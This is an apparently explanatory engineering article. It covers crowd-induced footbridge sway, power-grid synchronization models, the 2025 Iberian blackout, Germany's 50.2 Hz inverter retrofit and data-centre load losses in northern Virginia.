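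A push in the direction of motion adds energy, whereas damping removes it, so Belykh and colleagues describe each walker as contributing negative damping. None of this requires the two people to change the timing of their steps. If the bridge has damping c₀ and each walker adds σ on average, where σ is negative, the total is c₀ + Nσ. It reaches zero at

N_crit = −c₀/σ,

and with more walkers any small sway grows exponentially.

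The example of the two mirror-image walkers simplifies the real effect. σ depends on how people place their feet and on the ratio between the bridge's frequency and the walking frequency. At some ratios it is positive, so walkers reduce the bridge's motion. In the simulations, walkers who balance according to their velocity relative to the deck can take energy out of the bridge, while those who balance according to their absolute velocity put energy in. Laboratory experiments with a moving treadmill and virtual reality give some support to the idea that people use absolute velocity, but nobody knows the proportions in a real crowd.

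Belykh and colleagues then simulated walkers joining a bridge, one every 20 seconds, up to 275. They used three models of walking. In one, a clock fixes the timing of each step, so the walkers cannot synchronize. In another, the timing shifts slightly as the deck moves. In the third, the walkers synchronize readily. In all three, the sway began to grow rapidly at about the point where the total damping became negative. Where the walkers could synchronize, the order parameter r rose after the sway had started.

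Negative total damping by itself is weak evidence against synchrony as the trigger, because any growing sway must gain more energy than it loses, even if synchronized walkers supply that energy. The model with fixed timing is stronger evidence, because it produces the instability even though its walkers cannot synchronize. Belykh and colleagues also separated σ into a part that ignores changes in timing and parts that come from those changes. The first part mattered most in triggering the sway.

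### Evidence from other bridges

The two accounts make different predictions for bridges that vibrate away from the walking frequency. Synchronization should be strongest on bridges that vibrate at about 1 Hz and very hard to achieve at half that frequency, since few people would slow their steps so much, but negative damping can act over a wide range of frequencies. On the Millennium Bridge, the centre span swayed at 0.49 Hz and the south span at 0.77 Hz. Both moved more often than the north span, whose frequency was closest to that of normal walking.

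The Clifton Suspension Bridge in Bristol provided a clearer case in 2003, when crowds crossed it during a balloon festival. Accelerometers recorded two sideways vibrations growing together, at about 0.52 and 0.75 Hz, neither of which matched the average walking frequency. White, Alexander and colleagues (2020), in *Characterisation of crowd lateral dynamic forcing from full-scale measurements on the Clifton*, put the onsets at 150 people for the slower vibration and 240 for the faster one. They measured the bridge again in 2017 with a smaller crowd, at most 151 people, and found that pedestrians added negative damping even when the sway was slight. They saw no minimum amplitude for this effect. This fits poorly with the account that people adjust their steps because they feel the deck move, though some of the measured values were uncertain.

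Engineers expected trouble from a 140-metre footbridge at Singapore's Changi airport and tested it with 150 volunteers. *Long span steel pedestrian bridge at Singapore Changi Airport* reports that the sway grew steadily even though the volunteers were told to walk casually, without matching their steps to the bridge's movement.

Belykh and colleagues collected about 30 cases of bridges that swayed sideways under pedestrians and found little direct evidence that the walkers had synchronized their footsteps. On the Toda Park Bridge in Japan, a video analysis estimated that 20% or less of the pedestrians were synchronized. In London, the walkers' sideways force followed the deck's motion while their vertical force remained random. If their footsteps had synchronized with the sway, the vertical force should also have become regular. The famous film of the London bridge shows heads and shoulders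 moving together, but this is not conclusive evidence of synchronized footsteps because people can move this way while their feet land at different times.

Some evidence does suggest that pedestrians synchronize with a moving bridge. On the Maple Valley suspension bridge in Japan, sensors at pedestrians' waists showed them moving at the bridge's frequency, though only intermittently.

### Why the right number does not reveal the cause

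Belykh, Jeter and Belykh (2017), in *Foot force models of crowd dynamics on a wobbly bridge*, built two models in which the wobble starts at 165 walkers. They call this threshold a prediction, but they chose the parameters to produce it. In the simpler model, with identical walkers, the wobble started exactly when all the walkers synchronized. This model also showed hysteresis, with the wobble persisting until the crowd fell below 135. In the more realistic pendulum model, repeated phase slips accompanied the bridge's first small movements, so the researchers suggested that crowd synchrony might be an oversimplified explanation of how the wobble starts. The 2021 simulations used the same pendulum model as their case of walkers who synchronize readily. When walkers joined one by one in those simulations, the bridge became unstable before the walkers synchronized.

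| Calculation for the north span | Source of the least certain value | Critical crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers' formula, damping ratio 0.0075 | k averaged from crowd tests | 73 |
| Engineers' formula, damping ratio 0.02 | k averaged from crowd tests | 195 |
| 2005 synchronization model | walkers' sensitivity fitted to the crowd test | just under 150 |
| Abdulrehem and Ott | walkers' sensitivity roughly estimated | 73 |
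| 2017 foot-force models | parameters chosen to match the crowd test | 165 |
| Crowd test | observed | 166 |

Every calculation contains at least one poorly known quantity, and adjusting it can bring the threshold to 166 whatever the mechanism. *Lateral Pedestrian Excitation of Footbridges* reports close agreement between the same tests and another model of synchronized walking. The measured law F = kV does not identify the mechanism either. In the 2005 model, each walker at the threshold contributes an average negative damping of about 74 newtons per metre per second, because 150 walkers are needed to cancel the bridge's damping of 11,000. An engineer who measured that value could not tell whether it came from a few people walking in step or from everyone trying to balance.

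Several measurements could distinguish between the explanations. In the 2005 model, doubling the spread of walking frequencies doubles the critical crowd size, while the spread is less central in the negative-damping account. Sensors on shoes would show whether footfalls lock before or after the sway grows. Experimenters could also put one person at a time on a moving platform, measure the force and any change in timing separately, and calculate the critical crowd size from those results alone.

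On present evidence, negative damping better explains how the sway starts. It accounts for bridges that vibrate far from the walking frequency, for two vibrations growing together, and for the effect at small amplitudes. The north-span test is less clear-cut, because the organisers had asked everyone to walk at the deck's frequency. The general derivation of σ assumes that nobody walks at that frequency, and it breaks down when someone does. When Belykh and colleagues simulated an extreme case with identical walkers, negative damping still came before synchrony. However, nobody recorded the footfalls of the real walkers.

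Synchrony probably matters more once the deck is moving strongly. Newland attributes the steady rise of force with velocity partly to individuals pushing harder and partly to more of them walking in time with the deck. On the Simone de Beauvoir footbridge in Paris, 80 to 100 walkers, 20 of them in step, produced a sway of 3 centimetres, and 60 people in step produced 6 centimetres. In the 2021 simulations, synchronization usually stopped the sway from growing further, but in extreme cases it increased the sway. The effect depends on when in the cycle people push.

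### The dampers

Arup could have stiffened the bridge to raise its natural frequencies above 1.3 Hz, the highest frequency it expected walkers to excite. For the centre span, this meant almost tripling the frequency, which would have required about nine times the stiffness and ruined the bridge's slim appearance. The engineers instead added damping, aiming to raise the damping ratio for sideways motion from 1% or less to between 15% and 20%. They installed 37 viscous dampers, which work like a car's shock absorbers, and more than 50 tuned mass absorbers, which are weights on springs that take up energy at a chosen frequency.

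On 30 January 2002, 2,000 people walked across the bridge three times at different speeds. The accelerations were typically less than a sixth of the agreed limits, and the bridge reopened the next month. This success does not favour either explanation. In both, the critical crowd size is proportional to the damping, so raising the damping ratio from 0.75% to 15% makes it 20 times larger. For the north span, the critical crowd becomes about 1,500 people in the engineers' formula and 3,000 in the 2005 model, far more than the span can hold.

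White and colleagues report that the London value of k predicted the onset of swaying on the Pedro e Inês footbridge in Portugal, so engineers can forecast a threshold from measurements on another bridge without knowing whether walkers synchronize their steps. The explanation still matters for new bridges, because a designer who believed that only synchronized steps were dangerous might leave the dampers off a bridge that sways at 0.4 Hz. Belykh and colleagues warn that a crowd could still set such a bridge moving.

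## The frequency of an electric grid

The generators on an electric grid need to stay in step, which *Spontaneous synchrony in power-grid networks* (2013) calls an imperative condition for a grid to function. A conventional generator has a heavy rotor that steam, water or gas turns inside coils of wire. In the simplest design, each turn produces one cycle of alternating voltage, so the rotor's angle is its phase. Across continental Europe, from Portugal to Turkey, generators share one frequency close to 50 cycles a second.

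The generators on a grid share a frequency without a central clock. Power flows along a line from the machine whose phase is ahead to the one whose phase is behind. A generator that runs slightly fast moves ahead and delivers more power, and the extra load slows its rotor, while a generator that falls behind delivers less power and speeds up. Their phases still differ, because a line between two machines with equal phases would carry no power. The order parameter r is therefore below 1 on any grid that delivers electricity.

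### The swing equation

*Comparative analysis of existing models for power-grid synchronization* (2015) derives the equation of motion for a generator from the conservation of energy. The power that a turbine supplies to a rotor flows out along the lines, is lost to friction and other damping, or changes the rotor's speed. The power needed to change the speed is proportional to the speed times the acceleration. Since the speed stays very close to its normal value, engineers treat it as constant in this product, so the power becomes proportional to the acceleration.

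A line with voltage V at both ends carries a power of (V²/X) sin δ, where δ is the phase difference and X is the line's reactance, its opposition to alternating current. If K_ij stands for V²/X, the most that the line between machines i and j can carry, then

M_i θ_i″ + D_i θ_i′ = P_i − Σ K_ij sin(θ_i − θ_j).

This is the swing equation. The phase θ_i is measured relative to a reference that turns at exactly 50 Hz, M_i is the machine's inertia, and D_i is its damping. P_i is the power the machine feeds into the grid, which is negative for a consumer such as an electric motor.

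Without the inertia term, this is the Kuramoto model on a network, with P_i/D_i as the natural frequency. The natural frequencies differ because some places produce power and others consume it, so engineers cannot remove this diversity. *Analysis of a power grid using the Kuramoto-like model* (2007) describes a distribution with two peaks, a positive one for generators and a negative one for consumers. The power engineers Bergen and Hill published a model of this kind in 1981. According to *Inertia perturbation theory for the inertial Kuramoto model* (2025), Bard Ermentrout seems to have reached the same equation independently while studying fireflies.

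### Two machines on one line

Suppose a generator supplies power P to a single consumer over a line of capacity K. In a synchronous state nothing accelerates, so the line must carry exactly P, and

sin δ = P/K.

If the line can carry 1,000 MW, a load of 500 MW needs a phase difference of 30 degrees, a load of 900 MW needs 64 degrees, and a load of 1,000 MW needs 90 degrees. Above 1,000 MW no synchronous state exists, as with two clappers whose tempos differ too much for their coupling. The generator then has more power than the line can carry away, so its rotor speeds up and falls out of step.

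The equation has a second solution at 180° − δ. It is unstable because, past 90 degrees, the line carries less power as the angle grows, so a generator that moves ahead of this solution keeps moving further ahead. As P rises to K, the two solutions meet at 90 degrees, and above K neither exists. The pull back towards the stable angle is proportional to K cos δ, which falls from 87% of K at 30 degrees to 44% at 64 degrees, so a heavily loaded line is less able to absorb a disturbance.

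With inertia, a disturbed machine swings back and forth around its stable angle at a frequency of √(K cos δ/M)/2π. Venkatasubramanian, Menuka and colleagues (2026) simulated a two-machine grid in *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes*. Lengthening the connecting lines from 50 to 150 km lowered this frequency from 0.96 to 0.63 Hz and the damping ratio from 7.9% to 1.2%. The simple swing equation predicts the slower swings, but with a constant positive D it also predicts that the damping ratio rises as the line weakens and that every small swing dies out. Swings that grow must therefore involve something the equation omits, such as the automatic controls that regulate a generator's voltage.

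### How fast the frequency falls

Adding up the swing equations of all the machines cancels the line flows, because the power that leaves one machine arrives at another. The average frequency of the grid therefore depends on total supply and total demand. Its rate of change after a sudden loss also depends on how much energy the rotors store. Engineers express this as the inertia constant H, which is how many seconds the rotors could supply the machines' full rated power from their motion alone.

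Take an isolated grid with machines rated at 30 GW and H = 2.5 seconds. The rotors store 75 gigajoules. If 1.5 GW of generation disconnects, the rotors make up the difference and lose 1.5 gigajoules a second, which is 2% of the store. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so the speed falls by 1% a second, and the frequency by 0.5 Hz a second. In general,

df/dt = −f₀ ΔP/(2HS),

where f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP the lost power and S the rated power. Doubling H to 5 seconds halves the initial rate to 0.25 Hz a second and gives other power stations more time to raise their output. The generators can stay synchronized throughout, all slowing down together. A falling frequency is a sign of too little power, whereas a loss of synchrony means that some machines no longer turn at the same rate as the others.

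### Conditions for a whole network

The Kuramoto threshold marks the point where some oscillators begin to lock, but a grid needs all of its generators. For a finite population in which every oscillator influences every other equally, Dörfler and Bullo (2010), in *On the Critical Coupling for Kuramoto Oscillators*, proved that all of them can lock if

K > ω_max − ω_min.

The condition depends only on the two most extreme natural frequencies. It is exact if half the oscillators have one extreme frequency and half the other. For other distributions, it can overestimate the coupling needed. A large population with frequencies spread evenly between −γ and γ locks at a coupling strength of about 1.27γ, while the condition requires 2γ.

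In a real grid, each line connects two particular places. *Synchronization in Complex Oscillator Networks and Smart Grids* (Dörfler, Chertkov and Bullo, 2012) proposed a synchronization condition for such networks also. To check it, one replaces each sine in the power balance with the angle itself, which makes the equations linear, and solves for the phases. The condition is that x, the largest resulting phase difference across any line, is less than 1. The true phase difference across any line should then be at most arcsin x. The condition is written ‖L†ω‖ < 1, where L is a matrix of the line capacities, L† is its pseudo-inverse, ω is the list of powers, and the double bars stand for the largest difference across a line. For two machines, x is P/K and the condition is exact.

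Whether a grid can synchronize depends partly on its layout. Suppose a generator and two consumers are connected in a triangle by three lines, each with a capacity of 1, and the generator supplies 0.6 units of power to each consumer. Each line from the generator carries 0.6, so x = 0.6 and the largest phase difference is 37 degrees. If one of these lines fails, the other must carry all 1.2 units, even though supply and demand are unchanged. Then x = 1.2 and no synchronous state exists.

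Dörfler and colleagues proved the condition for several kinds of network, including those without loops, and checked it on 1.2 million random networks. They estimate that it holds with a probability of 99.97%, though they also constructed networks for which it fails. They then tested it on 1,000 variants of each of ten standard test grids, with random changes to half the loads and a third of the generators, and it was correct every time. The average error in the largest phase difference was at most 1.2 degrees, and about 0.24 degrees for a Polish grid with 2,383 nodes.

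In another test, they disconnected a generator and raised the demand in one region. The formula predicted that a critical line would reach its limit when demand was 22.20% above forecast, and in the simulation the grid lost synchrony at 22.33%. The threshold was calculated from coupling and diversity before the event, which nobody managed to do for the footbridge. However, the formula was compared with simulations of oscillator models, so the result shows that the mathematics is accurate but not whether a real grid fails as the model does.

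### Why inertia causes jumps and hysteresis

The inertia M does not appear in any of these conditions. Dörfler and Bullo proved that inertia changes neither the synchronous states nor their stability against small disturbances. It does affect whether a machine that is out of step can return to synchrony.

A single generator connected to a large grid obeys the same equation as a pendulum with friction and a constant twisting force, as *Comparison of coupled nonlinear oscillator models for the transient response* (2019) shows. The power P corresponds to the twisting force, and K to the strength of gravity. If the pendulum starts out hanging still and P is less than K, it settles at a tilt, which corresponds to synchrony. If it is already spinning, its momentum can carry it over the top repeatedly under the same twisting force.

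With weak damping, the slowest whirl that can keep going is one that barely clears the top. The twist supplies an energy of 2πP per turn, and damping removes about 8D√(K/M). Setting these equal gives the coupling at which a whirling machine finally locks:

K ≈ M (πP/4D)².

For P = 0.5, D = 0.2 and M = 1, the upper threshold is about 3.9. If the coupling K falls slowly, a synchronized machine stays in step until K = 0.5. If K then rises again, the machine stays out of step until K reaches the upper threshold, which is nearly eight times larger. Doubling the inertia M doubles the upper threshold to 7.7 and leaves the lower one at 0.5.

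In a population, the same momentum keeps many oscillators drifting even when the coupling is strong enough to hold them if they were already locked. Once the pull is strong enough to capture a group of them, the feedback through r can lock a large part of the population almost at once. According to *Hysteretic transitions in the Kuramoto model with inertia* (2014), which examines the model's hysteresis in a network laid out like Italy's high-voltage grid, Tanaka, Lichtenberg and Oishi introduced the inertial version. In *Kuramoto model of synchronization*, Gupta, Campa and Ruffo (2014) compare the transition to an abrupt on-off switch when the model includes inertia and noise.

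Solar panels and batteries have no rotor, so modern grids mix units with and without inertia. *Hybrid Synchronization with Continuous Varying Exponent in Decentralized Power Grid* (2024) reports that the synchrony of such a mixture can also jump and show hysteresis. On a real grid, protective devices usually disconnect lines or machines that have lost synchrony, so operators have to reconnect them rather than wait for the coupling to restore synchrony.

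### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

A blackout in Spain and Portugal left more than 50 million people without power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025, a mild, sunny day. The official account is *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), which 49 experts prepared for ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:08 | Oscillation at 0.63 Hz, mainly in Iberia |
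| 12:19–12:22 | Oscillation at 0.2 Hz, Iberia against eastern Europe |
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise quickly |
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW disconnects near Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnects in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Iberia begins to lose synchrony with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France open |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects |

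The two oscillations had different origins. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that the expert panel traced the first to a converter, the electronic device that connects a solar or wind plant to the grid. The second was a known oscillation of the whole European grid, in which large regions swing against each other. Maio's *Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* notes that the damping of this second oscillation became negative at around 12:19, so the swings grew.

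Operators in Spain and France responded in line with the theory of synchrony. They reduced Spain's exports to France, first by 800 MW and later by 500 MW, which lowered P. They also reconnected about ten lines inside Spain, which raised K. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues show that damping recovered from near zero to about 6% for the first oscillation and 4% for the second. But these measures also raised the voltage.

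The reason is reactive power, which moves back and forth between the electric and magnetic fields of the equipment without doing useful work. Producing it raises the voltage, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. A transmission line produces a nearly constant amount of reactive power and absorbs an amount that grows with the square of its current (Bialek, 2026, *Iberian blackout*). Spreading less power over more lines leaves each with less current, so the network absorbs less reactive power. Operators had also switched off some shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power, because the voltage dipped during the oscillations.

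Most solar and wind plants in Spain absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. When large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW after 12:32, their absorption also fell, by about 100 megavars (the unit of reactive power) according to Albustami and Taha's *The Iberian Blackout* (2025). The plants near Granada were absorbing another 165 megavars when a transformer's overvoltage protection disconnected them. The main grid was then at 417.9 kilovolts, well below Spain's limit of 435, but the protection responds to the voltage on its own side of the transformer. Each disconnection removed more absorption, which raised the voltage at other plants and disconnected them too.

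ENTSO-E's panel found several contributing causes. Renewable plants did not adjust their reactive power to the voltage, and several conventional plants that were supposed to adjust theirs did so too little. Operators had to switch shunt reactors by hand, and about 42% of the reactors' capacity was unconnected at 12:32. Spain allowed higher voltages than Portugal, so the margin before equipment disconnected was small, and some plants disconnected earlier than the rules permitted.

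### How much of this a synchronization model explains

The collapse took 84 seconds from the start of the fast voltage rise to the final separation. A synchronization model describes roughly the last five seconds. By then Spain had lost so much generation that power had to flow in from France, while the direct-current link was still sending power out. In terms of the two-machine case, P on the remaining lines was rising while the loss of generators weakened the forces holding the two regions together.

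Wang, Montanari and Motter (2026), in *Rethinking the green power grid for stability, not just for climate*, simulated this stage on a model of the European grid. Starting from a loss of 1,916 MW in southwestern Spain, they reproduced frequency deviations above 1 Hz in Iberia and much smaller ones in France. Because they took the loss as given, the simulation does not explain why the plants disconnected.

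In their simulations, quadrupling the inertia in Iberia slowed the spread of the disturbance to 36% of its original speed. Power Magazine reports that in the panel's simulations, higher inertia would not have prevented the loss of synchrony. Both results are consistent with the swing equation, in which inertia slows a change of frequency but does not increase the power that a line can carry. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, also denied that low inertia was the cause. The operator had an interest in that conclusion, but experts from Austria and Hungary led the panel.

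The oscillator model cannot describe the voltage rise. *Critical links and nonlocal rerouting in complex supply networks* (2015) assumes the same constant voltage everywhere, and *Large-deviation properties of resilience of power grids* (2014) includes only active power, the kind that does useful work. Letting the voltage vary in the formula for K would make the forecast worse. *A Time-to-Boundary Margin for Transient Stability* (2026) reports that the voltage rose from about 418 to 435.4 kilovolts before synchrony was lost. Since K = V²/X, this rise would increase the coupling by 8.5%, and the model would show the grid becoming safer as it approached collapse.

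The western North American blackout of 10 August 1996 fits an account based on synchrony better. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues describe how the loss of two lines cut the damping of a north-south swing from about 8% to 2%. Later, the swings grew from 25 to 1,600 MW in about seventy seconds. But this growth required negative damping, which the plain swing equation does not produce.

The Iberian cascade also had a threshold, the point where the voltage rise from one disconnection was enough to cause the next. Albustami and Taha developed a method for calculating this threshold in advance and tested it on a simulated 2,000-node grid that reproduced the Iberian mechanism. The method flagged every event that set off further disconnections before slower controls could respond. It requires the settings of each plant's protective devices and the voltage where they measure it, which operators in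 Spain did not have for many plants.

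## Data centres and solar inverters that react to the same grid signal

Many devices disconnect from the grid when voltage or frequency passes a fixed setting, as solar and wind plants did during the Iberian blackout. The change in voltage or frequency reaches all of them at almost the same time, so thousands can disconnect together without influencing one another, like street lamps responding to dusk. The group disconnects more abruptly when the devices have similar settings.

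### The arithmetic of trigger settings

Suppose each device disconnects when a signal s rises past its own setting. The share of devices that have disconnected is then

F(s) = the share whose setting lies below s.

If 1,000 devices are set to disconnect at frequencies spread evenly between 50.2 and 51.2 Hz, a rise from 50.19 to 50.21 Hz disconnects 10 of them. If every device is set to 50.2 Hz, the same rise disconnects all 1,000. In general, the number of devices that a small rise disconnects is proportional to the density of settings at the current signal level, just as the density of natural frequencies determines how many oscillators lock.

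Unlike the Kuramoto model, this system has no critical amount of diversity at which the character of its response changes. If the settings follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, about two thirds of the devices disconnect as the signal moves through a range of 2σ centred on the mean. Halving σ makes the response twice as steep. Anyone who knows the settings can calculate the whole response curve in advance.

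### Shared fluctuations without coupling

A street lamp reacts only to the present light, but many systems also carry the effects of past inputs. In 1953 the Australian statistician Patrick Moran considered why lynx numbers rise and fall together in distant parts of Canada, and showed that shared weather could be enough. Let x and y be the deviations of two separate populations from their usual sizes. Each year a fraction a of the old deviation remains and the weather adds something new:

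x_new = a x + e,  y_new = a y + f.

Moran's theorem states that if the weather effects e and f have a correlation of ρ, the populations also end up with a correlation of ρ. Each population's variance and the covariance between them all settle at 1/(1 − a²) times the corresponding value for the weather, so this factor cancels in the correlation. If a is 0.9 for one population and 0.5 for the other, the correlation falls to 0.69ρ. In both cases, the correlation between the populations is proportional to ρ, with no threshold.

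Shared random disturbances, which physicists call common noise, can produce complete synchrony in oscillators. Suppose random kicks hit two identical oscillators at the same moments, and each kick shifts an oscillator's phase by ε sin θ. A small gap between the two phases is then multiplied by 1 + ε cos θ. Kicks widen the gap as often as they narrow it, but it still shrinks on average, because widening a gap by 20% and then narrowing it by 20% leaves 96% of it (1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96). With ε = 0.2, the gap shrinks by an average of about 1% per kick and halves every 69 kicks. Jun-nosuke Teramae and Dan Tanaka proved in 2004 that weak common noise synchronizes a wide class of identical oscillators. Independent noise or a difference in natural frequency keeps the gap from closing.

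### The 50.2 Hz problem

Until 2011, German rules required solar installations on local low-voltage networks to disconnect when the grid frequency reached 50.2 Hz. ENTSO-E's *Dispersed Generation Impact on CE Region Security* (2014) explains that small generators can endanger people by keeping a local network live after it loses its connection to the main grid. Such limits are meant to switch the generators off in that case, because an unusual frequency is a sign that the connection has been lost. A tight limit did no harm while there were few installations.

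By 2011 there were hundreds of thousands of these solar inverters. According to *Grid-related ancillary services*, a page by the German economics ministry (BMWi), about 9 GW of solar power could have shut down abruptly on a sunny day. The reserve for the whole continental grid could replace only 3 GW.

A fault that European grid operators already planned for could push the frequency to 50.2 Hz. The largest single loss of demand in their plans was 2 GW, for example from the failure of the cable that exports power to Britain. In ENTSO-E's simulations, a loss of this size carried practically no risk of raising the frequency to 50.2 Hz from 50.0 Hz, but a real risk of doing so from 50.1 Hz, even at typical demand. Around midday on 4 May 2012, the frequency was about 50.1 Hz in normal operation.

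ENTSO-E also simulated a sunny day with low demand, assuming Germany and Italy had completed their planned retrofits. The frequency started at 50.1 Hz. The loss of 2 GW of demand raised it to 50.2 Hz, where 6,253 MW of generation disconnected. The frequency then fell past 49.8, 49.7 and 49.6 Hz, where smaller groups of generators reached their lower limits, and at 49.5 Hz more than 5,000 MW disconnected. The frequency kept falling until customers were automatically disconnected.

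This cascade involves both negative and positive feedback. Solar plants that disconnect because the frequency is too high bring it back down, but so many disconnect at once that it falls too far. When generators disconnect because the frequency is too low, it drops further and reaches the levels at which others disconnect. BMWi estimates that German wind, biomass and other plants with a total capacity of 27 GW would have shut down at 49.5 Hz.

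*Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011) recommended reprogramming some inverters, the devices that convert a solar panel's output to alternating current, to reduce their power gradually as the frequency rose. For about two thirds of the retrofit, it proposed keeping an abrupt cut-off but distributing the cut-off frequencies at random by inverter type. The consultancy Ecofys and the University of Stuttgart wrote the study, according to VDE FNN, a German forum for grid technology that helped commission it.

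Random cut-off frequencies smooth the population's total response, although each unit still switches off abruptly. If 9,000 MW of solar power had cut-offs spread evenly between 50.2 and 51.5 Hz, a rise to 50.3 Hz would disconnect about 690 MW. If each inverter instead reduces its output gradually, even identical units no longer cause a sudden drop in total output. *Einordnung des Verhaltens dezentraler Erzeugungsanlagen bei Frequenzabweichungen* (Döring, Beier and colleagues, 2018) assumes that output falls by 4% for each tenth of a hertz above 50.2 Hz. At 50.3 Hz, 9,000 MW of such inverters would reduce their output by 360 MW.

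The study counted about 315,000 installations that needed changes, excluding small rooftop systems, and estimated the cost at 65 to 175 million euros. Most required a technician to visit the site. pv magazine (2014) reported about 400,000 affected systems, half of them upgraded by that August. The programme eventually covered about 500,000 solar installations with a capacity of 14.5 GW, including larger plants that had to change their lower limit.

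The 50.2 Hz retrofit was complete by the end of 2018. Döring and colleagues estimated that 2.65 to 3.35 GW of German generation on low-voltage networks could still disconnect at a critical frequency, compared with a German limit of 3.16 GW. Many other European countries had not started retrofits. Clean Energy Wire's *Solar power poses no risk to German grid stability* reports that gradual reduction of output has been mandatory for new inverters across Europe since 2018 and has already helped to stabilise the frequency.

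A rule had fixed this setting and network operators could count the installations, so engineers were able to identify the threshold before it caused a collapse.

### Six voltage dips in Virginia

Northern Virginia has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centres. At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrestor failed on a 230-kilovolt line there and caused a short circuit. The line's protection disconnected it within a fraction of a second and then tried to reconnect it, since many faults clear by themselves. This fault was permanent, so every attempt caused another short circuit and voltage dip.

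NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* reconstructs the event. NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, sets reliability standards for the continent's grids. The controls allowed three reconnection attempts at each end of the line. The first attempts happened at both ends simultaneously and the others at different times, so the voltage dipped six times in 82 seconds, including the dip from the original fault. Each dip lasted 42 to 66 milliseconds and reduced the voltage nearby to 25% to 40% of normal.

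About 1,500 MW of demand, all of it from data centres, disappeared when the sites' own equipment switched them to backup power. The utility had not disconnected any of them. Sites that relied on batteries usually returned to the grid as soon as the voltage recovered. In another design, a flywheel supplies power while a diesel engine starts, and staff typically have to reconnect the site by hand.

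Most of the loss came from another control scheme, which counts voltage dips and moves the site to backup power, typically after three within one minute. The site then stays off the grid until someone reconnects it. About 1,260 MW of load disconnected at the third dip and stayed off for hours.

The rule is reasonable for a single data centre, because repeated dips may mean that its supply is about to fail. But the same dips reach neighbouring sites, so if every site disconnects at the third dip, they all disconnect together. Sites with a limit of two dips would have disconnected within a second, and those with a limit of four about five seconds after the third dip. The length of the counting window also matters. The first three dips came within 16 seconds, and no other three came closer together, so a site that required three dips in 15 seconds would have stayed connected throughout.

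The data centres responded to a shared input with almost no diversity. The dips came from the faulty line and would have occurred at the same times even if no data centre had reacted. The voltage later rose to 7% above normal because demand had fallen, but most of the loss had already happened. In principle, someone with the reconnection schedule and a list of the sites' counting rules could have calculated the loss beforehand, but grid operators had not anticipated it. NERC recommends that they take such losses into account when they configure reconnection attempts. If the line had been reconnected only once, it would have produced two dips, too few to trigger a rule that counts to three.

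### The larger loss of July 2026

A similar loss of about 1,500 MW followed in February 2025. On the morning of 22 July 2026, an overheated connection failed on another 230-kilovolt line in the area, and about 3,800 MW of load moved to backup power. It was the largest such event PJM, the grid operator for a large part of the eastern United States, had experienced. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) gives PJM's account and a preliminary timeline from Dominion, the local utility.

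The reconnection attempts followed almost exactly the same schedule as in 2024.

| Event | Seconds after first fault, 2024 | Seconds after first fault, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Second dip | 0.5 | under 1 or 2 |
| Third dip | 16 | 16 |
| Fourth dip | 21 | 21 |
| Main loss of demand | 16 (1,260 MW) | 24 (2,970 MW) |
| Fifth dip | 76 | 76 |
| Sixth dip | 82 | 81 |
| Second loss of demand | – | 91 (1,099 MW) |

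The first loss in 2026 is consistent with the three-dip rule, although it was recorded eight seconds after the third dip. The two losses total 4,069 MW, but Dominion's total demand fell by 3,869 MW, so either the figures are approximate or some sites had returned between the two losses.

*PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event*, an article on the grid operator's news site, PJM Inside Lines, attributes the second loss of demand to the first. When 2,970 MW of demand disappeared, the voltage rose, as it had in Spain when the lines carried less current, and the high voltage caused more data centres to switch to backup power. If so, these data centres were reacting to the earlier ones leaving the grid, and not only to the faulty line.

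The timeline allows another explanation for the second loss, which came 67 seconds after the first but only 10 seconds after the sixth dip. Sites set to disconnect after five or six dips would also have left at about that time, without any influence from the others. High voltage may still have been the cause, since the utility was disconnecting equipment to lower the voltage at that moment. Records showing which protective function operated at each site would settle the question.

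### How shared input becomes coupling

The feedback that PJM describes can be added to the arithmetic of trigger settings. Let b be the rise in voltage for each megawatt of demand that leaves, and let n be the number of megawatts whose settings lie within one unit of voltage above the present level. Each megawatt that leaves then causes

R = b n

further megawatts to leave. If R is below 1, an initial loss L grows to L/(1 − R) and stops. If R is above 1, the cascade continues until few sites have settings near the current voltage. R plays the same part as K in the mean-field magnet, whose threshold is also 1.

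Suppose that data centres drawing 4,000 MW disconnect at voltages spread evenly over a range that starts just above the present voltage, and that each loss of 1,000 MW raises the voltage by 1% of its normal value. If the range is 10% wide, 400 MW disconnect for each 1% rise, so R = 0.4, and an initial loss of 1,000 MW elsewhere grows to a total of about 1,670 MW. If the range is narrower than 4%, R is above 1 and all 4,000 MW disconnect. Feedback therefore creates a critical amount of diversity, which does not exist when the signal comes only from outside. With evenly spread settings, the critical range equals the voltage rise that losing all the sites would cause.

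If high voltage caused the whole second loss in Virginia, each megawatt lost in the first wave led to the loss of about 0.37 megawatts in the second. A ratio below 1 fits with the absence of a third wave, but operators and automatic controls were also lowering the voltage. The ratio could be higher on another day, because b depends on the state of the grid and n depends on which sites are still connected.

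The frequency peaked at 60.092 Hz, against a normal 60 Hz and a peak of 60.047 Hz in 2024. The data centres returned within 30 minutes. An uncontrolled return could also be a problem, since a large block of demand reconnecting at once is a sudden change in the opposite direction. The German retrofit addressed this by making inverters wait before reconnecting.

### Rules for staying connected

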